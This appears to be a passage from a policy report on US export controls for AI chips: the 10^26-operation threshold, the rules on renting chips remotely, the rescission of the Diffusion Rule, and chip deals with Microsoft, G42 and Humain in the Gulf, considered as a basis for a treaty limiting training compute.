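The threshold of 10^26 operations may not single out the most advanced models, as it was supposed to. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. If BIS had enforced 4E091, Anthropic would not have needed a licence under it to send the weights of the models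 below the threshold abroad.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion of the figures, started in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that they are consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that one version of Fable used 3 × 10^26 operations. If that is right, 4E091 would have covered the strongest models and missed capable ones just below them.

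Better algorithms explain much of this. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025, when BIS published the Diffusion Rule, would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by the end of 2026, slightly less than the French company used.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large AI developers start at 10^25 operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the French company's run, because its ten thousand H100s would reach that total in 23 days.

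The LessWrong discussion was mainly about international agreements. backslashN called the figures bad news for proposals that depend on monitoring large clusters, since developers outside those clusters may soon have enough computing power to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require, and guessed that reproducing the early version of Fable would still take about 10^26 operations with the latest methods. backslashN's objection has less force against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose ban begins at 10^24 operations, but it is a good reason to let a treaty's threshold be revised.

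The figures also raise the question of which training stages count as part of a run. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports how much the second stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. According to backslashN, McCandlish has confirmed that Anthropic's operation counts include this second stage.

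A developer could do the pretraining in Virginia and the reinforcement learning in Abu Dhabi. Applying a threshold to the whole model would then require someone to add up the computation done at both sites, which might have different operators and export conditions. Under 4E091, BIS would also have had to decide which data center counted as the plant that produced the weights.

### Why renting a chip has not counted as exporting it

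The controls described so far depend on the controlled item moving, but in the usual cloud arrangement the chips stay where they are. A customer in Shanghai, for example, sends data and instructions to a server in Kuala Lumpur and receives the results. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to US export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server, provided that they could not download it or receive its code.

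A Chinese company needed a US licence to buy ten thousand H100s, but it could rent them in another country without one. This distinction made sense while BIS was mainly worried about who possessed the equipment. It makes much less sense for training, since a developer gets the same model whether it owns the cluster or rents it for thirty days.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to deal with part of this by requiring US cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers were and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer was going to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the estimated number of operations in the training run, an estimate that the October 2024 data-center program and the Diffusion Rule left out.

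Whether the proposal applied depended on the operator's nationality. An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi would have had to comply, but an Emirati operator with the same chips would not, unless it was reselling an American company's services. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the training reports were based. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021.

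Congress has tried to change the underlying law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to a restricted item much as it controls the item's export. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress, and the House passed the bill again in January 2026. The gap was evidently still open that June, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a different bill, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries are "renting what they can't buy". Under their bill, cloud providers could report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not have to, so it would give the government much less than the 2024 proposal.

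### The May 2025 statement on training

Meanwhile, on 13 May, BIS (2025) used its existing powers to issue a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It concluded that access to advanced chips for training could assist military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

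Crowell & Moring, a law firm, counts three situations in which the statement says that a licence may be necessary. In each of them, the training is for a company with headquarters in one of those places:

- A supplier sends chips to somebody, such as a foreign cloud provider, who will use them for the training.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips changes their use or user so that the training can take place.
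- An American supports the training, for instance by providing services under a contract.

A Chinese customer triggers the requirement only if the supplier, provider or American also has "knowledge" that the finished model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose, or a user of that kind, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. A provider that sees strong signs of a military customer therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask. This test of what a company knows about its customer is separate from the question in international law of what a state must know before it shares responsibility for another state's wrongdoing.

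Under the statement, an American operator in Abu Dhabi that rents ten thousand H100s to a Chinese developer needs a licence if the contract names a military intelligence agency as the end user, but not if the developer is training a model to recommend shoes. Most advanced models fall between these cases, because the same model can write advertising copy and look for weaknesses in an enemy's software. The operator would then have to judge the likely use from the developer's other clients, its owners and anything it had disclosed about its plans.

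To follow the statement, cloud providers have to find out who is renting their chips for training, where that company's headquarters are and what the model is for. Companies that sell chips have to ask similar questions about the data centers they supply. Guidance that BIS published at the same time recommends additional review of any site able to power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power roughly 7,000 of them. At half speed, they would reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations in a little over three days.

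The statement sets no compute threshold for training, so a small model for a weapons program can require a licence even though a run of 10^26 operations for a Chinese retailer might not. That is reasonable for a rule about weapons and spying, but it provides little basis for a compute limit.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed much of the remaining gap in November 2026 with a rule that it said was meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence to send the chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies even if nobody knows of a military purpose. The rule does not define renting a chip as exporting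 it, so Wiley reads it as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share resources and work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's chips between two linked buildings.

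The condition also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center later begins to serve such a customer, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence, even if that party had nothing to do with the original export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centers that were already serving these customers until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

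The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. Operators had been relying on the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, so some may well dispute the suggestion that they needed a licence all along.

Like the chip limits of the Diffusion Rule, the new threshold is based on computing speed, not how long the chips are used. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s for a year without crossing it and do about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than enough for a run that the draft treaty would ban. A developer that rented 1,000 for one day would cross it, even though it could do only about 4 × 10^22 operations. A developer could also stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers, although combining them in one training run would be harder.

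The French company's ten thousand H100s are thirteen times the threshold, but the rule does not apply to them because the company and its owners are French. If a Chinese group bought the company halfway through the run, the operator in Abu Dhabi would need a US licence to continue serving it, even though the chips, the building and the model had not changed.

That licence would connect the United States to the run more closely than anything in the Diffusion Rule. BIS would be approving a particular customer's use of particular chips abroad, under a rule whose stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models by such companies. If BIS approved the application and the run exceeded an agreed compute limit, other states could say that the United States had authorised the training, not merely sold the equipment for it. The rule requires no such approval for a run in Abu Dhabi by a French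 or Indian developer, however large, so other states could not say this about that run.

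## The rescission of the Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The November 2026 rule on remote access also removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. The Diffusion Rule had then been law for 22 months, and BIS had openly declined to enforce it for the last 18. During those 18 months, the export conditions in US law differed from those companies had to follow in practice. Any treaty that relied on US export conditions would have had to specify which set applied.

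### From announcement to removal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission of the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the requirements would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement later.

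The announcement did not change the text of the regulations. A US agency normally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one. If it only stops enforcing the old rule, the legal duties remain, and a later administration can resume enforcing them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into this at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but wrote in the PDF of the same announcement that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

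GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished, and concluded in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. But it also found that the order not to enforce it was itself a new rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress then has a period in which it can vote the rule down. The department had not sent them the order.

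The Commerce Department argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO had accepted a similar argument in 2024, when the Education Department gave student-loan borrowers a year without the usual penalties for missed payments. But those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, whereas BIS had in effect suspended licensing and reporting duties for every exporter. Commerce had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to present the order as an internal matter.

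This left exporters in an unusual position, because they might need a legal defence for following an agency's public instructions. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A company that had sent 60,000 H100s to India without a licence could argue that it had relied on BIS's own announcement, which is probably a good defence.

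The French company's run in Abu Dhabi took place in the spring of 2026, in the middle of this period. The regulations still included a national allocation for the UAE, but BIS was not applying it. If a treaty had obliged the United States to uphold the export conditions "in force" under its own law, a US official and a foreign inspector could have disagreed about whether those conditions included the allocation.

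BIS ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when its new rule took effect. It is an interim final rule, which applies at once but which BIS can revise after public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

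### The dispute over the Diffusion Rule

American technology companies were among the Diffusion Rule's strongest opponents. Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the rule would do nothing for US security and would restrict technology already common in gaming computers. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that it would hand most of the world market for AI chips to Chinese suppliers. Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and export risks, pointed out that BIS repeated much of the industry's criticism when it explained in May 2025 why it was dropping the rule.

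Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a narrower position in February 2025. He supported the security standards for data centers but wanted the government to drop the limits on quantity. He worried most about the ranking of countries, because customers in places such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel could not be sure that American companies would be able to supply them in a few years, and might turn to Chinese suppliers.

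The European Commission objected to the ranking too, because it divided the European Union. A company in Germany could buy chips without limit while one in Poland faced a cap, although both countries are in the EU's single market. On the day BIS released the rule, two commissioners said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The Trump administration also said the rule was badly designed. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one.

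The officials who drafted the rule saw it as a bargain. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would get the most advanced American models and the large clusters needed to train them. BIS intended to create a "trusted technology ecosystem", a phrase quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

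Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, defended the bargain in a January 2025 analysis. He argued that China could not yet make enough advanced chips to replace American ones abroad, so the United States could ask for a lot in return for access to its chips.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether that claim about Chinese supply is true. A data-center company in Jakarta will probably accept strict American conditions if it can't get fifty thousand comparable chips from Huawei. If it can, the United States may lose both the sale and any information about how the company uses its computing power. The availability of Chinese chips could change within a few years, and it limits any scheme based on US export conditions, because those conditions do not apply to training on chips with no link to US technology.

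Defenders of the rule can partly answer the complaint about ranking. An American or German cloud company with universal approval could have built a large data center in Warsaw without using any of Poland's allocation, and Polish customers could have rented computing power there. But a Polish company that wanted to own its chips would still have faced the limits, and the Commission had objected on behalf of companies as well as governments.

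The administration has since begun ranking countries for its own reasons. Its November 2026 rule singles out five countries for their risk of diversion, all of which were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. The new rule does not impose the national quotas that Microsoft disliked on these countries, but it does treat buyers differently according to where they are headquartered. A Malaysian company needs a licence to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, while an American company there does not, as long as the exporter reports the shipment.

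### What lapsed and what survived

BIS had controlled AI chip exports since October 2022, and the Diffusion Rule added to those controls. Chip exports therefore remained regulated after the rule was rescinded.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Worldwide licence requirement and national allocations | Removed |
| Control on model weights | Removed |
| Licence requirements of 2022 and 2023 for groups of countries under stricter controls | Restored |
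| Licence requirement of November 2023 for companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they are | In force |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Kept from the Diffusion Rule |
| Exception for manufacturers handling chips during production | Kept from the Diffusion Rule |

The October 2024 program of standing approvals for data centers came from a separate rule, and BIS describes the rescission as covering only the changes that the Diffusion Rule made. Conditions in individual licences bind a company because BIS wrote them into its licence, so they did not end with the Diffusion Rule.

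US export law is a less awkward basis for counting every AI chip than it was in 2024, because the foreign direct product rule still applies to these chips wherever they are shipped. The United States can claim jurisdiction over an Nvidia chip shipped from Taipei to Berlin, even though the shipment does not need a licence. A treaty could use that jurisdiction to require a report of every shipment, whereas a count based only on licences would still miss chips sent to Germany.

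Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the Diffusion Rule moved part of the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters to another section of the regulations. This part covered the most powerful chips. When BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not make clear whether the relocated part still applied.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might therefore have believed that it could buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence. BIS first confirmed the licence requirement in its guidance of 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring (2026) say the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

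Administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) puts its length at 18 months, but the guidance came less than 13 months after the May 2025 announcement and less than 17 months after the Diffusion Rule itself. GAO's decision supports the officials' legal position, because the requirement stayed in the regulations throughout. But BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule that put it there, so a company could easily have misunderstood whether it still applied. Nobody has published a count of the chips such subsidiaries bought in that period.

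### Chip exports without a worldwide rule

After May 2025, the US government's say over a training run abroad depended much more on the country. India had a national allocation under the Diffusion Rule but was outside the older licence requirements, so Indian companies without Chinese parents could again buy any number of chips without a licence or the conditions attached to one. In countries where buyers still needed a licence, BIS generally presumed approval unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country.

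The administration meanwhile began to promote exports. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for customers abroad. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and guarantees. Participants must still follow export controls, but the program sets no limit on training. If a data center with US government financing later hosted a run that broke a compute limit, other states could point out that the United States had helped pay for the equipment as well as allowing its export.

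It also negotiated with governments one at a time. The best-known agreements are with Gulf states. In 2025 the United States also signed nonbinding technology memoranda with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and it suspended work on the British one within three months.

Malaysia went further in an October 2025 trade agreement, promising to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. A year later BIS still put Malaysia on its list of five high-risk countries, so the promise evidently did not guarantee it stable terms.

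Policy toward China changed direction as well. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and attached several conditions:

- The chip must be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay orders from American customers.
- The total computing power of a product sent to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
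- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The buyer must screen its customers and have security procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Like the Diffusion Rule's percentage ceilings, the 50% condition sets a proportion and no absolute limit. It protects American buyers' priority but does little to limit the size of a training run. If American customers had received 300,000 H200s, China could receive up to 150,000. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so 150,000 of them in one cluster, running at half speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 15 days.

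BIS also tried to write a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It sent the White House a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and set up a more streamlined framework.

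The hardware site 3DTested reports that the withdrawn text would have required foreign companies to invest in the United States in return for chips. It also cites an official who told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft. That is hard to reconcile with its submission to the White House as a final rule, though the label may reflect the form used for the submission more than how settled the policy was.

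The November 2026 rule is narrower than the worldwide framework BIS had promised. It focuses on Chinese customers and on five countries through which chips might reach them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to that list without a new agreement or a vote in Congress, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Under the rule, BIS will also watch for host states that tolerate evasion, and may penalize them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export-control system. This makes the government of the country where the data center stands responsible for misuse of the chips. Under a compute limit, other states would probably ask the United States why the exporter should not share that responsibility.

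### Building a treaty on conditions that one government can change

The Diffusion Rule had gaps, but it was public. An Emirati official could look up the UAE's allocation, compare it with India's and work out what an approved company had to report. Other governments could also see that the rule didn't require anyone to report the number of operations in a training run. They had no right to enforce the rule, but they could judge how much it would help to monitor a compute limit.

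Outsiders often can't see the conditions on an individual licence, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licence applications and decisions confidential. They learn of conditions mainly when a company or government reveals them. Licences can still be the better instrument for a particular site. BIS could, for example, require one operator in Abu Dhabi to report every run above 10^24 operations. But if only BIS and the operator know about the condition, other states can't tell whether the United States is enforcing it or has quietly removed it.

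Both kinds of condition share a weakness, which is that the United States can withdraw them unilaterally. It stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule through a press release, before most of the rule's requirements had taken effect. If a treaty had relied on the rule's twice-yearly chip reports to estimate how much training was taking place abroad, those reports would never have arrived. Unless the treaty itself required the reports, the United States would have broken no promise by cancelling them.

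Drafters could address this by making the conditions a treaty obligation. Each exporting state would promise to keep certain minimum terms in its rules and licences, such as a requirement to report every large training run, and could add stricter ones. A government that dropped these terms would breach the treaty, and under the law of treaties it could not use a change in its own regulations as an excuse. The treaty could let inspectors see licence conditions in confidence to protect security details.

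US nuclear exports offer a precedent for lasting conditions. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants to buy American reactors or fuel must normally sign an agreement guaranteeing safeguards on them. The guarantee continues for as long as the country has the material, even if the rest of the agreement ends. Chip conditions are much less durable. Those of the October 2024 program could lapse while the chips were still in place and able to train a model.

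A treaty could give chip conditions the same permanence, but the exporting state would lose flexibility. A government worried about Chinese competition would want to be able to loosen its terms at short notice. The United States has changed its chip-export policy several times since January 2025, and it would have to give up some of that freedom before other states could treat its export conditions as a reliable part of a compute limit.

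## The conditions on chips sent to the Gulf

The US government has negotiated chip exports to the Gulf largely one company at a time, and it has published few of the terms. The main recipients are Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Other states have to rely on short official statements, press reports and the companies' own accounts to find out what the companies promised in return.

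### Microsoft's deal with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees G42, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). He is G42's chairman and a brother of the UAE's president. G42's conduct could therefore be harder to separate from that of the Emirati state than Microsoft's is from that of the United States.

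G42 also had close ties to China. It had built its data centers with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm had held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its Chinese investments (Middle East AI News, *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*). It began removing the Chinese hardware in 2024. The Biden White House liked Microsoft's investment in G42 because it displaced Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024).

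Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is between the two companies despite its name. Microsoft (2024) presented it as a binding assurance to the US and Emirati governments, which the companies had consulted closely. Microsoft later wrote that the companies had also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the draft in response.

Microsoft says the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI, and checks on customers. The companies must meet or exceed US standards in each area. The list gives little detail about the actual duties. For example, checking customers could mean looking at their ownership once or asking about every large training run. Microsoft also doesn't explain whether either government could enforce the agreement if one of the companies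 broke it.

Press reports are the source for the known limits on who may enter or use the sites. Axios reported in December 2024 that a US licence required Microsoft to bar from its UAE facility anyone from a country under a US arms embargo and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 screens customers, workers and visitors at its own data centres and doesn't let Chinese nationals work there. It also monitors activity inside in real time, so a jump in computing could alert it that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

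G42 was promoting these measures while it was asking for chips. It isn't clear which of them BIS later made compulsory.

### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September, in the form of GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. The announcement was awkward for the White House because President Trump had said that such chips would stay in the United States (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025).

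The A100 is an older chip with a little under a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. On that basis, the two amounts equal roughly 6,800 and 19,000 H100s, although Microsoft doesn't explain how it converted the newer chips. If the French company had rented the computing power of ten thousand H100s from Microsoft, the chips from the Biden-era licences would not have been enough.

Microsoft says it uses the chips to provide access to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. The chips also run applications such as its Copilot assistant, and Microsoft works with G42 to serve public bodies, companies and consumers across the UAE. Nearly all of this is inference. But a Microsoft research lab in Abu Dhabi has also helped train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Kenya and other African countries, and Microsoft doesn't specify where that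 training took place.

This described Microsoft's business, which the company could change. Microsoft says the earlier licences included "cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" and the later ones "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but it mentions no condition limiting the chips to inference.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a wider agreement called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. They planned a campus of data centers with 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. Mattone estimates that the campus will eventually hold 2.5 million AI chips.

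The published text of the agreement, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It refers to "joint commitments" and "robust US security standards" without listing either, and gives the two governments 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress. Another government could not use the text to check whether the UAE was meeting its commitments.

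According to a longer announcement from the US Commerce Department, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The governments reserved its computing power for "US hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and would work together on customer checks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and promised that American companies would operate the data centers.

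The French company would presumably have had to rent from one of these cloud companies instead of directly from G42. The announcement doesn't explain who approves a cloud provider or whether its customers need approval too.

The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (G42, 2025). When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The United States would then be both the exporting state and the operators' home state, even though an Emirati company is building the cluster.

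The UAE also promised to invest in American data centers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls in July 2026, it noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). This is the most specific public commitment in the arrangement, and it does not concern how anyone uses the chips.

### The authorizations of November 2025

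On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At Nvidia's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 88,000 H100s if "GB300" means a single processor, or twice as many if it means Nvidia's module of two. Either way, G42 alone could buy more than the roughly 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule had allocated to the entire UAE for three years.

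Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements and would monitor compliance, so some details may still have been unsettled when the department announced the approvals. It didn't publish the requirements, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them to Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

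Any duty to report training is most likely in the reporting requirements, but only the US government and the companies know whether those requirements include one. They might cover only the location of each chip, as the Diffusion Rule's mostly did, or also what each customer does with its computing power, as those of the October 2024 data-center program did.

### How the July 2026 rule changed the terms in the UAE

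BIS replaced much of this arrangement eight months later, when it let approved recipients in the UAE have AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists eight American companies, including Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and covers their subsidiaries. It also covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but it covers G42 and Core42 only for a limited time. Other Emirati state-owned companies still need approval. BIS also intends to review favourably licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi.

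The rule requires both the company receiving the chips and "all end users" to be on the approved list. A cloud customer such as the French company probably would not count as an end user, because the regulations use the term for someone who receives the item, and a customer renting computing power does not receive the chips. The rule has no cap on the number of chips, no limit on training and no requirement to report training.

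The rule may also have ended earlier conditions, because licence conditions, like those of the October 2024 data-center program, generally lapse once the items no longer need a licence. Microsoft and G42 were therefore probably free of the conditions on chips they already had, unless they had made the same promises in a separate agreement. The rule would not have ended the assurance agreement between the companies.

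G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts before then. BIS explains that the two must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what this means. It might require an American headquarters, American shareholders or only a new legal registration. G42 has considered selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

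A treaty limiting compute might count training toward the total of the operator's home state. Under that rule, if G42 became an American company, training runs at its data centers would count toward the United States' total instead of the UAE's, even if the chips, staff and customers stayed the same. States would first need to agree on how to determine a company's nationality.

### Deliveries and new approvals

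The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the campus is expected to have its first 500 megawatts running in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published in late October, says 200 megawatts were expected to open in 2026, but that figure covers only the first part of Stargate UAE, which might explain the difference.

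Saudi Arabia is further behind. On the day of the November 2025 authorization, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times the number the Commerce Department approved. Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia set out a smaller plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

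The smaller plan would probably fit within the existing authorization, but Musk's site would not, because at the same power per chip, its 500 megawatts would supply about 160,000 chips. Humain would need further approvals for that site, and each would give BIS a chance to add or tighten conditions.

The United States has since extended its exports to Qatar. On 23 November 2026 it announced approval of 300,000 advanced chips, up to 200,000 of which will go to American-owned data centers there, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). At least 100,000 would therefore be outside those data centers, nearly three times as many as in G42's first authorization. Morgan Lewis had predicted that the UAE rule would become the template for other Gulf countries, but the Qatari approval has a public limit on quantity, which the UAE rule lacks.

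### Microsoft, G42 and Humain compared

| | Microsoft in the UAE | G42 in the UAE | Humain in Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | American shareholders and other investors | Emirati group chaired by the national security adviser, with Microsoft as a shareholder | Company backed by the Saudi government |
| Operator | Microsoft | G42 and Core42; OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Humain; a planned site with xAI |
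| Permitted customers | No public list | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers on the campus; no public list elsewhere | No public list |
| Security duties | Assurance agreement; unpublished licence terms, which may have lapsed | Assurance agreement; unpublished terms of 2025, which may have lapsed | Unpublished terms of 2025 |
| Reporting | No public terms | Unpublished terms of 2025; voluntary monitoring | Unpublished terms of 2025 |
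| US power to stop further supply | Remove Microsoft from the approved list | Let the approval expire in April 2027, or end it sooner | Refuse further licences |

The US government has the most control over Microsoft's chips. It can regulate the parent company directly, so it could order Microsoft to stop a training run on chips already in Abu Dhabi. It could also threaten G42 and Humain with penalties or export blacklisting, but their own governments might tell them to carry on. If the US stopped deliveries, the two companies could still use the chips they already have.

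The threat of halting exports is strongest while a company is still waiting for most of its order. Humain has a lot to lose, with 35,000 chips authorized out of a planned 600,000. The United States is therefore well placed to ask for reports on training, but its leverage will shrink as more chips arrive or if Chinese suppliers can offer comparable ones.

### Limits on training and reports of training

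No published condition on any of the three companies limits the size of a training run or requires anyone to report it. The unpublished terms could include such a condition, but other states could not check it.

In February 2026, G42 announced a monitoring system called a "Common Operating Picture", which is the closest thing to a public promise. G42 says it will provide continuous evidence of where its American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system would use cryptography instead of periodic audits to track computing across G42's regulated clusters, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. The UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains, in January 2026.

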